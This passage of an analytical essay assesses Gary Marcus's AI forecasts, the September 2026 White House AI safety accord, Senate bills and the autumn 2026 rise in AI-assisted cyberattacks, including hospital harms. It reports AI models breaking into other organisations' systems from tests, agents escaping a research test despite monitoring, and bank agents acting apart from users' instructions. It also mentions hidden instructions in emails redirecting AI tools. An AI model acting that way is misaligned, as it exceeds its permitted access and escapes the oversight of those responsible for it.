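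Marcus has a partial defence, because his target was mostly the idea that making models bigger would be enough. Companies have since made many other changes, such as training models on problems with checkable answers and giving them tools. In Antithesis' 2026 interview *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he argues that the companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods while still claiming that scale alone will work. This is a reasonable account of what has happened, but his prediction about pure language models has become hard to test. If a language model with ordinary software around it counts as a hybrid, almost no product is a pure language model, so the prediction can hardly fail.

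In that interview he also said that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every area, needs breakthroughs that will take at least a decade. That is a proper forecast and could still come true, but his record gives little reason to rely on it. He also suggested that the industry might be a bubble because its systems lose money. Karpf noted that by September Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row. Investors could still have overpaid, but the claim about losses no longer held for one of the largest companies.

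Some of his other doubts have held up better than others. He once told GZERO Media that driverless cars had received over $100 billion of investment without delivering on their promise, but Waymo's cars have since driven more than 100 million miles without a driver. He also said that most valuable uses of generative AI would need people to stay involved for the near future, which still seems right for medicine. Futurism reports that he doesn't expect AI to take people's jobs any time soon, and it is too early to tell whether he is right.

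Marcus has mostly been wrong about the best that models could do, but predicting how they will go wrong is a different skill, and there he has mostly been right, apart from his warning about the 2024 election. He told the Senate in 2023 to worry about chatbots that give bad medical advice or act as therapists, about agents with access to the internet, and about false information that leads to an accidental war. By the end of 2026, each of these had led to lawsuits or a serious incident. Some of them were not hard to predict, though, and anyone who issues many warnings will get some right.

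### Whether regulation depends on his doubts

Most of Marcus's case for regulation would still hold if he were wrong about how capable AI is. A review before release makes sense both for a chatbot that gives bad advice and for a model that gives excellent advice to someone building a weapon. A company should pay for the damage its agents do, whether through incompetence or skill. If anything, the case gets stronger as models improve, because more people give them important work and their failures do more damage.

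His confidence that humanity would survive is more open to doubt. It rests partly on the belief that machines will not be superintelligent or try to take over any time soon, and Marcus has repeatedly underestimated how fast models would improve. Someone who trusts him on harm should therefore consider extinction more likely than he does, though not necessarily as likely as Hubinger does. His separate argument that humans are resilient doesn't depend on timing, but it gets weaker as the imagined AI gets more capable.

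Marcus's case for a pause also depends on his doubts about what generative AI can do. He would lift the pause when companies can ensure reliability, but no system is perfectly reliable, so somebody would have to choose an acceptable error rate for each use. A rate that is fine for brainstorming could be far too high for an agent that controls a pump. Whoever chooses the rate would also have to weigh what people lose by waiting. If generative AI were as limited as Marcus has often said, they would lose little. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is even partly right, a long pause could lead to a great many deaths, and Marcus would have to show that it would prevent more.

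## The White House accord of 29 September 2026

On 29 September, President Trump had lunch at the White House with a group of technology executives, and he and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord formalised the voluntary approach that Marcus criticised on Fox six days later. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six executives as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI, and the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). Trump posted the accord, one page of text and one of signatures, on his social network, Truth Social.

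"Super Intelligence" here is Trump's new name for AI. He signed an executive order the same day telling federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The accord therefore covers the frontier models that companies already train and sell, and has no special connection to the hypothetical machines that worried Coxon and Hubinger.

Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, and neither did any Chinese company. Jeff Bezos of Amazon did attend the lunch, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

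### The four commitments

The signatories promised "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text at length, and none of the quoted commitments comes with a date, a duty to publish anything or a penalty. The closest to a deadline is a promise to have processes for resolving issues promptly. Companies have to fix the problems they find, but the accord provides for no further action if they don't.

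The first layer is a set of internal controls run by the company's own staff. The staff must monitor what models can do, and how well aligned they are, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The last requirement is obviously a response to the summer's incidents. Mascellino noted that Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from a test.

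This layer applies during training as well as deployment. Unlike the pre-release review that Marcus proposed in 2023, it can therefore cover a model that the company never plans to release, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. But the listed areas do not include suicide, delusion or flattery. The wording "areas like" lets a company add them but does not require it to, so the accord offers little to the families suing over chatbots.

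The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether anyone has fixed the problems. Employees can see far more than a visitor can, but they work for the people whose plans they might have to interrupt. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. The companies promised to "empower" their internal teams, but each company decides whether that includes the power to stop a training run.

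For the third layer, each company must bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the work. The phrase "as intended" may be a bigger weakness, because it means the auditor judges the controls against the company's own intentions. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's monitoring gave research tests less attention than coding work. An auditor could have truthfully reported that the monitoring was operating as intended, and the agents would still have escaped from a research test the following month. An audit would be much more useful if it also assessed whether the company was monitoring the right things, which the accord allows but does not require.

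The fourth layer is a committee of independent directors. It receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and must make sure that the company fixes the problems they find. This is potentially the strongest layer, because a board can stop a release or dismiss a chief executive, which no auditor can do. Its strength in practice depends on who controls the board. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors he disagrees with. In 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay releases, but the later break-in happened during a test, not a release, so the committee may never have had a decision to make.

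The arrangement looks a lot like the one for company accounts. American law requires listed companies to have an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. But financial auditors apply accounting standards that the company didn't write, and they publish their opinion. A separate public body inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. Congress added the inspections and the prison penalty in 2002, after the collapse of Enron. The energy company had hidden its debts despite having an outside auditor and an audit committee, which is roughly the structure of the accord.

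### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to do that, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." He also called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The comparison to a constitution doesn't really work, since courts enforce a constitution and the accord isn't legally binding. No agency can fine a company for breaking the accord, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

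According to *Media Monitor* (2026), *Newsweek* objected that AI is fundamentally unable to conceive of morality, and that morality is perhaps the last word one would associate with corporate boardrooms. The first objection doesn't apply, because the promise binds the executives, not their models. The second is too cynical. Companies keep many promises that no law enforces, especially when customers, employees or rivals would notice if they didn't. But a company has less reason to keep a promise that outsiders can't check, and outsiders can't check most of this one.

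A voluntary promise can also acquire some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission and the states can act against companies that deceive their customers, which is roughly the theory behind Florida's suit against OpenAI. A company would risk such action if it falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls. Companies that sell shares must also be careful about what they tell investors. Basu reports that Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But these laws punish only deception, so they don't cover a company that hires an undemanding auditor and describes the audit accurately.

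### The case for a voluntary agreement

Trump and the companies signed the accord just 17 days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. By contrast, Congress had passed no general law on AI safety in the three years since Marcus testified. That speed matters if the danger is growing month by month, but its benefit depends on when the companies act, and they did not commit to a date.

Flexibility is probably a better argument. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model for misalignment, and a law that prescribed today's methods could force companies to keep using them after researchers had found better ones. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working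 with AI companies instead of regulating them. Companies may well share information with a government partner that they would hide from a prosecutor. The usual reply to the flexibility argument is that Congress can set the goal and let an agency update the methods, as Marcus has wanted since 2023.

Trump argued mainly that the US needed to stay ahead of China, yet he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). That makes the competition argument somewhat self-fulfilling, because a rule that both countries adopted would do little to reduce either country's lead. Two weeks earlier, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had argued that the US could strengthen AI safety without losing the race (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*,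 2026).

The accord seems to support Warner here. Its signatories called the four layers critical to a safe future and committed to them whether or not the law requires it. If they meant it, they will bear most of the cost anyway, and a law requiring the same layers should add little beyond paperwork and legal fees. It would mainly burden companies that weren't going to keep the promise. The competition argument is much stronger against rules that go further, such as a long wait before each release.

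The signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". There is a reasonable case for trying the controls first and legislating once people know which ones work. But Congress can learn from the trial only if it sees the results, and the companies did not promise to publish any.

Supporters of the accord disagreed about how much it achieved. Basu reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Earlier that month, Amodei had asked for considerably more, including limits on the rate of progress. According to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026), many of the executives at the White House had called for a slowdown. The accord's four layers do not include one.

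### What Marcus and Wheeler found missing

Marcus said on PBS that evening that self-regulation was "not enough". The summary published by PBS News doesn't include his argument, but his earlier proposals make it fairly clear what he found missing. He wanted somebody outside the company to decide, before a wide release, whether the evidence of safety was good enough. Under the accord, outsiders can look at the controls, but only the company can decide to hold a model back. He is not against industry standards; in August he had proposed evolving standards backed by criminal liability. The accord provides for the standards but not the liability.

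Tom Wheeler (2026), who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, made a related objection a week later in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, published by the Brookings Institution. He argued that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This seems more important than the complaint about penalties, because a penalty achieves little if the company also decides what counts as a breach. A company could keep all four promises with a team of 200 and an auditor who stays for months, or with a team of three and an auditor who stays for a week.

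The companies understand the technical details of their models better than any official, and defenders of the accord could cite this as a reason to let them decide what to monitor. It is a weaker reason to let them set the minimum, since they would pay for a stricter one and other people would get much of the benefit. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, suggested a middle course to reporters, saying the companies might work out rules they could operate under, with some form of certification, possibly like the international standards for quality management. A shared standard would at least let outsiders compare the companies' audits.

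The White House could in principle put pressure on a company that broke its commitments, but its record on openness is not encouraging. When it finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August, it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The accord is more open, since anyone can read it.

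MAGA Inc., a political action committee that supports Trump, received some of its largest individual donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million between them, The Straits Times reported. These donations are a reason not to rely on the president as the only person who might enforce the accord, though they don't show that money made the accord lenient. Trump had favoured light regulation for years, and Amodei, whom Basu describes as a bogeyman for Trump's movement, signed the same text.

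In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, before the accord, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

### The bill that Ted Cruz blocked

On the day of the signing, Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made several safety measures compulsory. It would have created an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call, developers of frontier models would have had to:

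- put safety plans in place
- give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

The reporting rule would have filled one of the accord's largest gaps. Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins at three companies about four months after they happened, and none of the four layers would require a company to disclose the next such incident any sooner. The 45 days would have given the government access to each model before its public release, but that access would not by itself have made the release subject to government approval.

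Warner requested unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, which blocked the bill. Because the Senate never voted on it, its failure is weak evidence of how many senators supported it.

Cruz's main objection was that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges", and he wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and said Congress should not legislate hastily or through a closed process.

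The complaint about haste is partly fair, because the bill did not yet have a number and passing it that way would have skipped the debate and amendments that a new regulator deserves. Warner answered that he had pared the bill down as far as possible and had not met a member of either party who thought Congress didn't need to act. Cruz's preference for judges is harder to assess. A court can protect a company from an arbitrary regulator, but few judges could evaluate a frontier model in 45 days without expert help, so judges would more plausibly review the board's decisions than replace the board. Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety and was working on his own bill on catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

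Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, argued against relying on the accord. He said the question was whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would restrain themselves when restraint might lower the price, not whether to trust any individual chief executive or board. An executive can be sincere about safety and still face that pressure, particularly if a rival is less careful. A binding rule helps such an executive because the rival has to follow it too.

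After the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and continue to deliberate, but he did not commit to any legislation. He pointed instead to the companies' "robust internal controls" and layers of review. Warner vowed to keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

### The ten-person board and the Super Intelligence Force

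Trump also said on 29 September that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. It would have been separate from the directors' committees inside each company and from the board in Warner's bill. He named no members and did not explain what the board could do if it found an unsafe tool. Unless a law gave it powers, the board could investigate only what companies chose to show it, though public criticism from a presidential board might still embarrass a company into acting.

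Trump also promised to name a new official to lead White House policy on AI. On 4 October, the day before Fox published its story about Marcus, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also be members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton may have been the official Trump had in mind.

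Choosing Clayton makes some sense, because the intelligence agencies he oversees track foreign hackers and foreign AI programmes. He also chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how audits and disclosure work in finance. But a task force of senior officials mostly coordinates what the government already does. It can't require a company to delay a model unless an existing law gives one of its members that power. It is also odd to have an intelligence chief handle cases such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide.

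### Testing the accord by its results

Coverage from the first week or so did not include the names of any auditors, a date for a first audit or the names of anyone on the ten-person board. A serious audit of a frontier company would take months, so it was too early to judge anyone. This early coverage does not show whether any of the six had commissioned an audit under the accord by December 2026, or whether Trump ever formed the board.

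Later evidence will be hard to interpret too. The companies did not promise to publish their audits, so a company that has published nothing may still have kept its word. A published audit may not be a result of the accord, because some companies were already making changes before the signing. Anthropic committed on 12 September to admitting outside evaluators, and OpenAI had begun to extend its monitoring after the break-in. The clearest sign that the accord had changed something would be if a company with no such plans named an auditor, described what the auditor could examine, and reported what it fixed as a result.

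The closest precedent for the accord is the set of voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from seven companies in July 2023. Four of the accord's six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, were among those seven, and Nvidia joined that September. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord is a little more specific because it gives the auditor a task and a committee to report to.

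The companies kept the earlier promises unevenly. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies that had made them, using only their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft was only 17%. Some companies with low scores may have had good security that they didn't disclose, but the voluntary promises did not lead every company to show that it was keeping them.

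The researchers could do this partly because the companies had promised, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, to report publicly what their systems could and could not do. The four layers of 2026 include no such promise, so anyone who tries to score them will have less information.

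## Cyberattacks and the risk to life, October to December 2026

Marcus also claimed on Fox that the White House's "self-policing approach" leaves infrastructure vulnerable. In the two months after the interview, attackers used AI agents much more, which tested part of that claim. The accord can't have started this rise, since British officials dated it to September and the six companies signed only at the end of that month. But the attacks provide evidence about what AI added to the danger and whether stricter rules for AI companies would have helped.

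In an early example, the day after Fox published its story, Pape (2026) reported in *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites* that attackers suspected of using AI had broken into South Korean banks. A loan agent here is a broker, not a program. The apparent failures were ordinary security lapses of a kind that American regulators keep pointing out.

### AI agents in American bank accounts

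On 22 October, Marcus (2026), in *Breaking news*, wrote that American banks were "taking hits from AI agents". He was relying on a story Axios had published that morning, which is less alarming than his headline. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that major banks had detected unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts. In general, the customers had given the agents permission and their own login details. Most banks forbid this, but people don't usually call it an attack. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), Mills said that "in a lot of cases" customers had handed over a username or password.

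More worryingly, people familiar with the matter told her that agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley replied that it had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms. Both accounts are hard to check, because many banks can't tell whether a customer asked for what an agent did, so they may miss a rogue agent or mistake an authorised one for rogue.

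Mills did not report that anyone had lost money. Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Most banks had authorised read-only access or were moving towards it, which lets an agent see a balance but not move money. That seems a sensible compromise, because the limit holds however unreliable the agent is.

Marcus also mentioned attacks on refrigeration systems in France on 11 October, which he said agents "may have" facilitated, a growing wave of attacks in Japan, and a Latin American hacking group called Cybercartel. He used Cybercartel to make the good point that hackers don't need frontier models to do serious damage. Stopping the development of new models would therefore not prevent the misuse of existing ones.

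Marcus headed the post with Sam Altman's remark of 3 October that the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits. The general principle is hard to dispute, and any country that allows cars accepts it. But drivers get some of the benefit of driving, while a patient in a hospital that criminals have attacked may never have used the AI product that helped the criminals.

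At the beginning of 2025, Marcus had warned in Politico of a "perfect storm" in cybersecurity because AI makes scams cheap, language models are easy to trick, AI-written code can contain security holes, and the new administration wanted to deregulate. His main example of a scam was a $25 million fraud that used faked video. (He called the victim a Hong Kong bank, but it was the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm.) He was right that attacks would get cheaper, but the attacks that most worried officials in late 2026 depended less on fooling people than on AI agents quickly searching computer systems for weaknesses.

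### The rise in attacks

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring, it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures don't count those separately. The number of attacks may also have grown less than the number of reports, because one break-in at a company that stores data for many others can produce many reports.

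Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published its annual review on 3 November. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. AI was helping people find far more software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC also forecast AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It partly blamed organisations that had bought "tech on the cheap".

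Three weeks later the agency announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements can both be right, because Horne had been comparing attacks with the flood of newly discovered software flaws, whereas the later announcement, in NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerned long-known weaknesses. Victims' reports may also have been slow to arrive. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reported that private security companies were tracking a rise too.

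*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agency's findings. Attackers had taken software designed for authorised security testing and combined it with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. The resulting agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness and had no tools that a typical attacker lacked. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, at least for now. The agency thought that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

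An old weakness can become much more dangerous simply because AI agents make it easier to find. The NCSC gave the example of a forgotten key (a credential that opens a computer system), which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes. To use invented figures, if an attacker has a 2% chance of finding a particular weakness in any one year, the organisation can expect it to go unfound for about 50 years. If agents raise the chance to 50%, that falls to about two years. Good practice would prevent the break-in in both cases, but in the first case an organisation that neglected it would probably never have discovered its mistake.

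On 5 December the FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses Trump's new name for AI. The FBI warned that since at least October attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against organisations around the world, in several critical infrastructure sectors including government and law enforcement. It said the attacks were largely automated, from the first search for weaknesses to the theft of data.

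The American government has long counted 16 sectors as "critical infrastructure", including hotels and office buildings as well as power and water, so the term alone doesn't mean that lives were at risk. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI did not name the American agencies targeted or say who was responsible. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal, state and local bodies and at infrastructure organisations.

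Skinner also described widespread outages a few weeks earlier at Microsoft, the Department of Agriculture, the National Security Agency and elsewhere. Officials attributed most of them to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident.

People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). In the break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, nobody had told the agents to attack. The summary also shows how hard it is to recall a tool. The code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting ARTEX, the tool the FBI highlighted, on 8 October. A count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, and about 90% of them first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers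 and professional testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

All this supports Marcus's claim that infrastructure was vulnerable, but it gives weaker support to his explanation, because the weaknesses were in the victims' systems and many of the attackers used open models. The accord binds each company to police its own models, and a stricter version with the same six signatories would still not have secured a forgotten key at a Japanese retailer. Resold access is a better example for Marcus, because a company that sells access to its model can check who is buying it and cut off resellers. Preventing the other attacks depends on whether regulation can reach open-weight models and whether governments make infrastructure operators take basic security measures.

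Marcus ended his October post by predicting that the AI industry would not take real responsibility, that the Trump administration would do little to hold it responsible, and that things would get worse. The British and American warnings suggest that he was right about the last prediction, at least up to early December. The other two are hard to judge because people will disagree about what counts as "real" responsibility. Two days after the October post, Marcus published another asking whether generative AI would do more harm than good, with the subtitle "Things aren't looking great." Most of his other posts from mid-October to early November were about money, including Anthropic's share offering and a fall in the stock market.

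### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The autumn's attackers mostly used cheap models, but test results published on 1 December by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, indicate what the best ones can do. The institute built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, that imitated a company's network. It hardened the range and did not deliberately plant a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models compromised the network unaided in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

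Progress had been quick. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, never succeeded on this range. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April. The NCSC responded to the new result the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it told organisations to expose less to the internet and to install security fixes within hours.

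Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- The network had no active defenders, so nobody was watching for intruders or trying to remove them. A well-staffed bank would have people doing this day and night, and agents are noisy enough to attract their attention. A small hospital may have nobody on duty at 3 a.m., and for a target like that the test is more realistic.
- The models ran with their safeguards off. An ordinary customer would have to get around those safeguards first. A thief who stole the model would not, and neither would someone running an open-weight model that had caught up.
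- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once it has a foothold than of whether it can get one.

The low cost matters even if real attacks would succeed much less often, though the result doesn't mean that anyone with $168 can take over a company. An attack is profitable on average when its chance of success is greater than its cost divided by the payoff. If a successful attack earns a $500,000 ransom, human hackers who cost $20,000 per target need to succeed at least once in every 25 attempts. At $168 per target, once in about 3,000 is enough. Real criminals have other expenses, such as laundering the money, so they would need to succeed more often than that. Still, cheap attacks make it worthwhile to target well-defended organisations and small ones, including many hospitals, that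 were not worth the trouble before.

### AI in defence

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Horne said in November that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. In the long run this could favour defenders, because a fix protects everyone who installs it. But attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw in systems that haven't been updated, and hospitals are often slow to install updates on equipment that patients are using.

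AI is harder to use for stopping an attack in progress. The NCSC acknowledged in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, though it thought they could do a lot with it. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

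The difference is partly about reliability, Marcus's usual complaint. An attacker can tolerate an unreliable agent because most failed attempts do the attacker little harm and a successful break-in is easy to recognise. A mathematician with a proof checker can tolerate one for the same reason. A defender's mistakes do more harm. Suppose an automated defence correctly allows 99.99% of the 100,000 legitimate actions it examines each day on a hospital's network. It would still interrupt the staff ten times a day, perhaps by cutting off the laboratory.

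The FBI nevertheless recommended automating first responses, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, and having staff review the decisions afterwards. That is probably right for most organisations, since an agent may do its damage before a person has read the alert. A hospital would need to be more careful about which systems it lets software disconnect. The FBI also advised organisations to require a person's approval before any AI tool that reads outside material, such as emails or invoices, makes payments or changes records, because an attacker can hide instructions in that material.

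### How a cyberattack can kill

Hospitals are the clearest example of how a cyberattack can endanger people. In a typical ransomware attack, criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment to restore them. Doctors may lose access to patients' records, scans and test results. Staff switch to paper, which is slower, and may have to carry blood results from the laboratory by hand. A doctor who can't see a patient's allergies or recent results has to wait or guess. The hospital may also turn ambulances away, so a person having a stroke travels for longer and loses more brain tissue before treatment.

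The harm spreads to hospitals that were not attacked. Christian Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego while a neighbouring hospital group was recovering from a ransomware attack in 2021. Compared with the four weeks before the attack, ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, the median wait rose from 21 minutes to 31, and confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47. The departments were slower than usual because they were also treating the other group's patients.

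The best-documented death followed a criminal cyberattack on 3 June 2024 against Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests and other laboratory services for hospitals in south-east London. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation had identified several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

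It can be difficult to prove that a cyberattack caused a death. In September 2020, a ransomware attack forced the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, to turn away emergency patients. An ambulance took a seriously ill woman to another city, which delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died. Prosecutors investigated the hackers for negligent homicide but concluded that they could not show the delay had made a difference, because she was already so ill.

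Statistics can detect deaths that no investigation of a single patient could prove. Hannah Neprash had helped build a database of ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Claire McGlave, Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay matched attacks on hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with claims records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They compared changes at the attacked hospitals with changes at hospitals that had not been attacked. This helped separate the effects of the attacks from those of, for example, a bad flu season, which would affect both groups.

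To estimate deaths, the researchers looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began. This matters because an attack changes who arrives afterwards. If ambulances take the sickest people elsewhere, the hospital's death rate could fall even while its care gets worse. The patients already there had been admitted before anyone knew about the attack, so it had not affected who was in the group.

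Normally, about three in 100 Medicare patients in hospital die there. The researchers found that this rose to about four in 100 during an attack, and estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years. The true total is probably higher, since the estimate leaves out younger patients and people whose ambulances went elsewhere. However, the attacked hospitals may have differed from the others in some way that the researchers didn't measure.

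Neither the Synnovis attack nor the attacks in the American study involved AI. They are evidence that cyberattacks can kill, and AI would add to that risk only if it led to more attacks or worse ones.

### Recognising a death from an AI-enabled attack

The harms that British and American officials described in late 2026 were mostly stolen data and intrusions. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, noted that some attacks seen by the NCSC had also caused downtime, which can be fatal in a hospital.

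It would be hard to know by December whether any of these attacks had killed someone. The public learned of the Synnovis death a year after the attack, and the American estimate came two years after the last attack it covered. To attribute a death to AI, investigators would have to link it to an attack, then show that the attackers had used AI and would not have succeeded without it. That last step is especially difficult because the NCSC found that the tools offered no new capability. A criminal who used an agent to break into a hospital might have broken in without it, but more slowly.

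AI's contribution would be easier to see in the number of attacks. The American estimate works out to 7 to 11 deaths a year among Medicare patients. If AI doubled the number of attacks on hospitals and each attack remained as harmful, we would expect another 7 to 11 deaths a year in that group. Marcus would then be right that AI causes deaths, even if nobody could say which patients would otherwise have lived.

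## The rules proposed and passed by December 2026

A victim who can't show that AI caused the harm will usually lose in court. This weakens the case for leaving AI safety to lawsuits, an approach Marcus has argued against since 2023.

### Whether lawsuits could replace regulation

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Hawley asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He suggested a private right of action, a law that would guarantee anyone hurt by generative AI the right to sue. He thought the threat alone would be powerful, and wondered how IBM would like to be sued for a hundred billion dollars. Marcus wanted to keep litigation available but thought it was too slow and existing law had gaps. That law might cover one false statement, but nobody had worked out how it applied to a foreign actor who produced billions of them. It was also unclear whether chatbots fell under Section 230, which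 shields websites from liability for what their users post.

The argument resumed in September 2026, when David Sacks shared an interview with the investor Joe Lonsdale, who called for liability and attacked regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, quoted his old exchange with Hawley and replied that a country can have both. According to Marcus, Hawley had come to support both by then. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

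Marcus went too far when he added that without the right regulation "liability is pointless". The families suing OpenAI rely mostly on ordinary negligence and product liability law, and judges have let some cases like these go ahead.

But for some harms, cause is hard to prove in court. If criminals successfully attacked 100 hospitals a year and a company's new model raised the number to 150, the model would be responsible for 50 attacks. Without further evidence, though, each hospital could show only a one-in-three chance that its own attack was among them. Civil courts usually require more than one in two, so all 150 hospitals would lose. If the model had raised the number to 250, all of them could win, and the company would pay for 100 attacks that would have happened anyway. A regulator can require precautions without tracing each attack, but it has to know in advance which ones work,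 and a bad guess imposes costs on everyone without making anyone safer.

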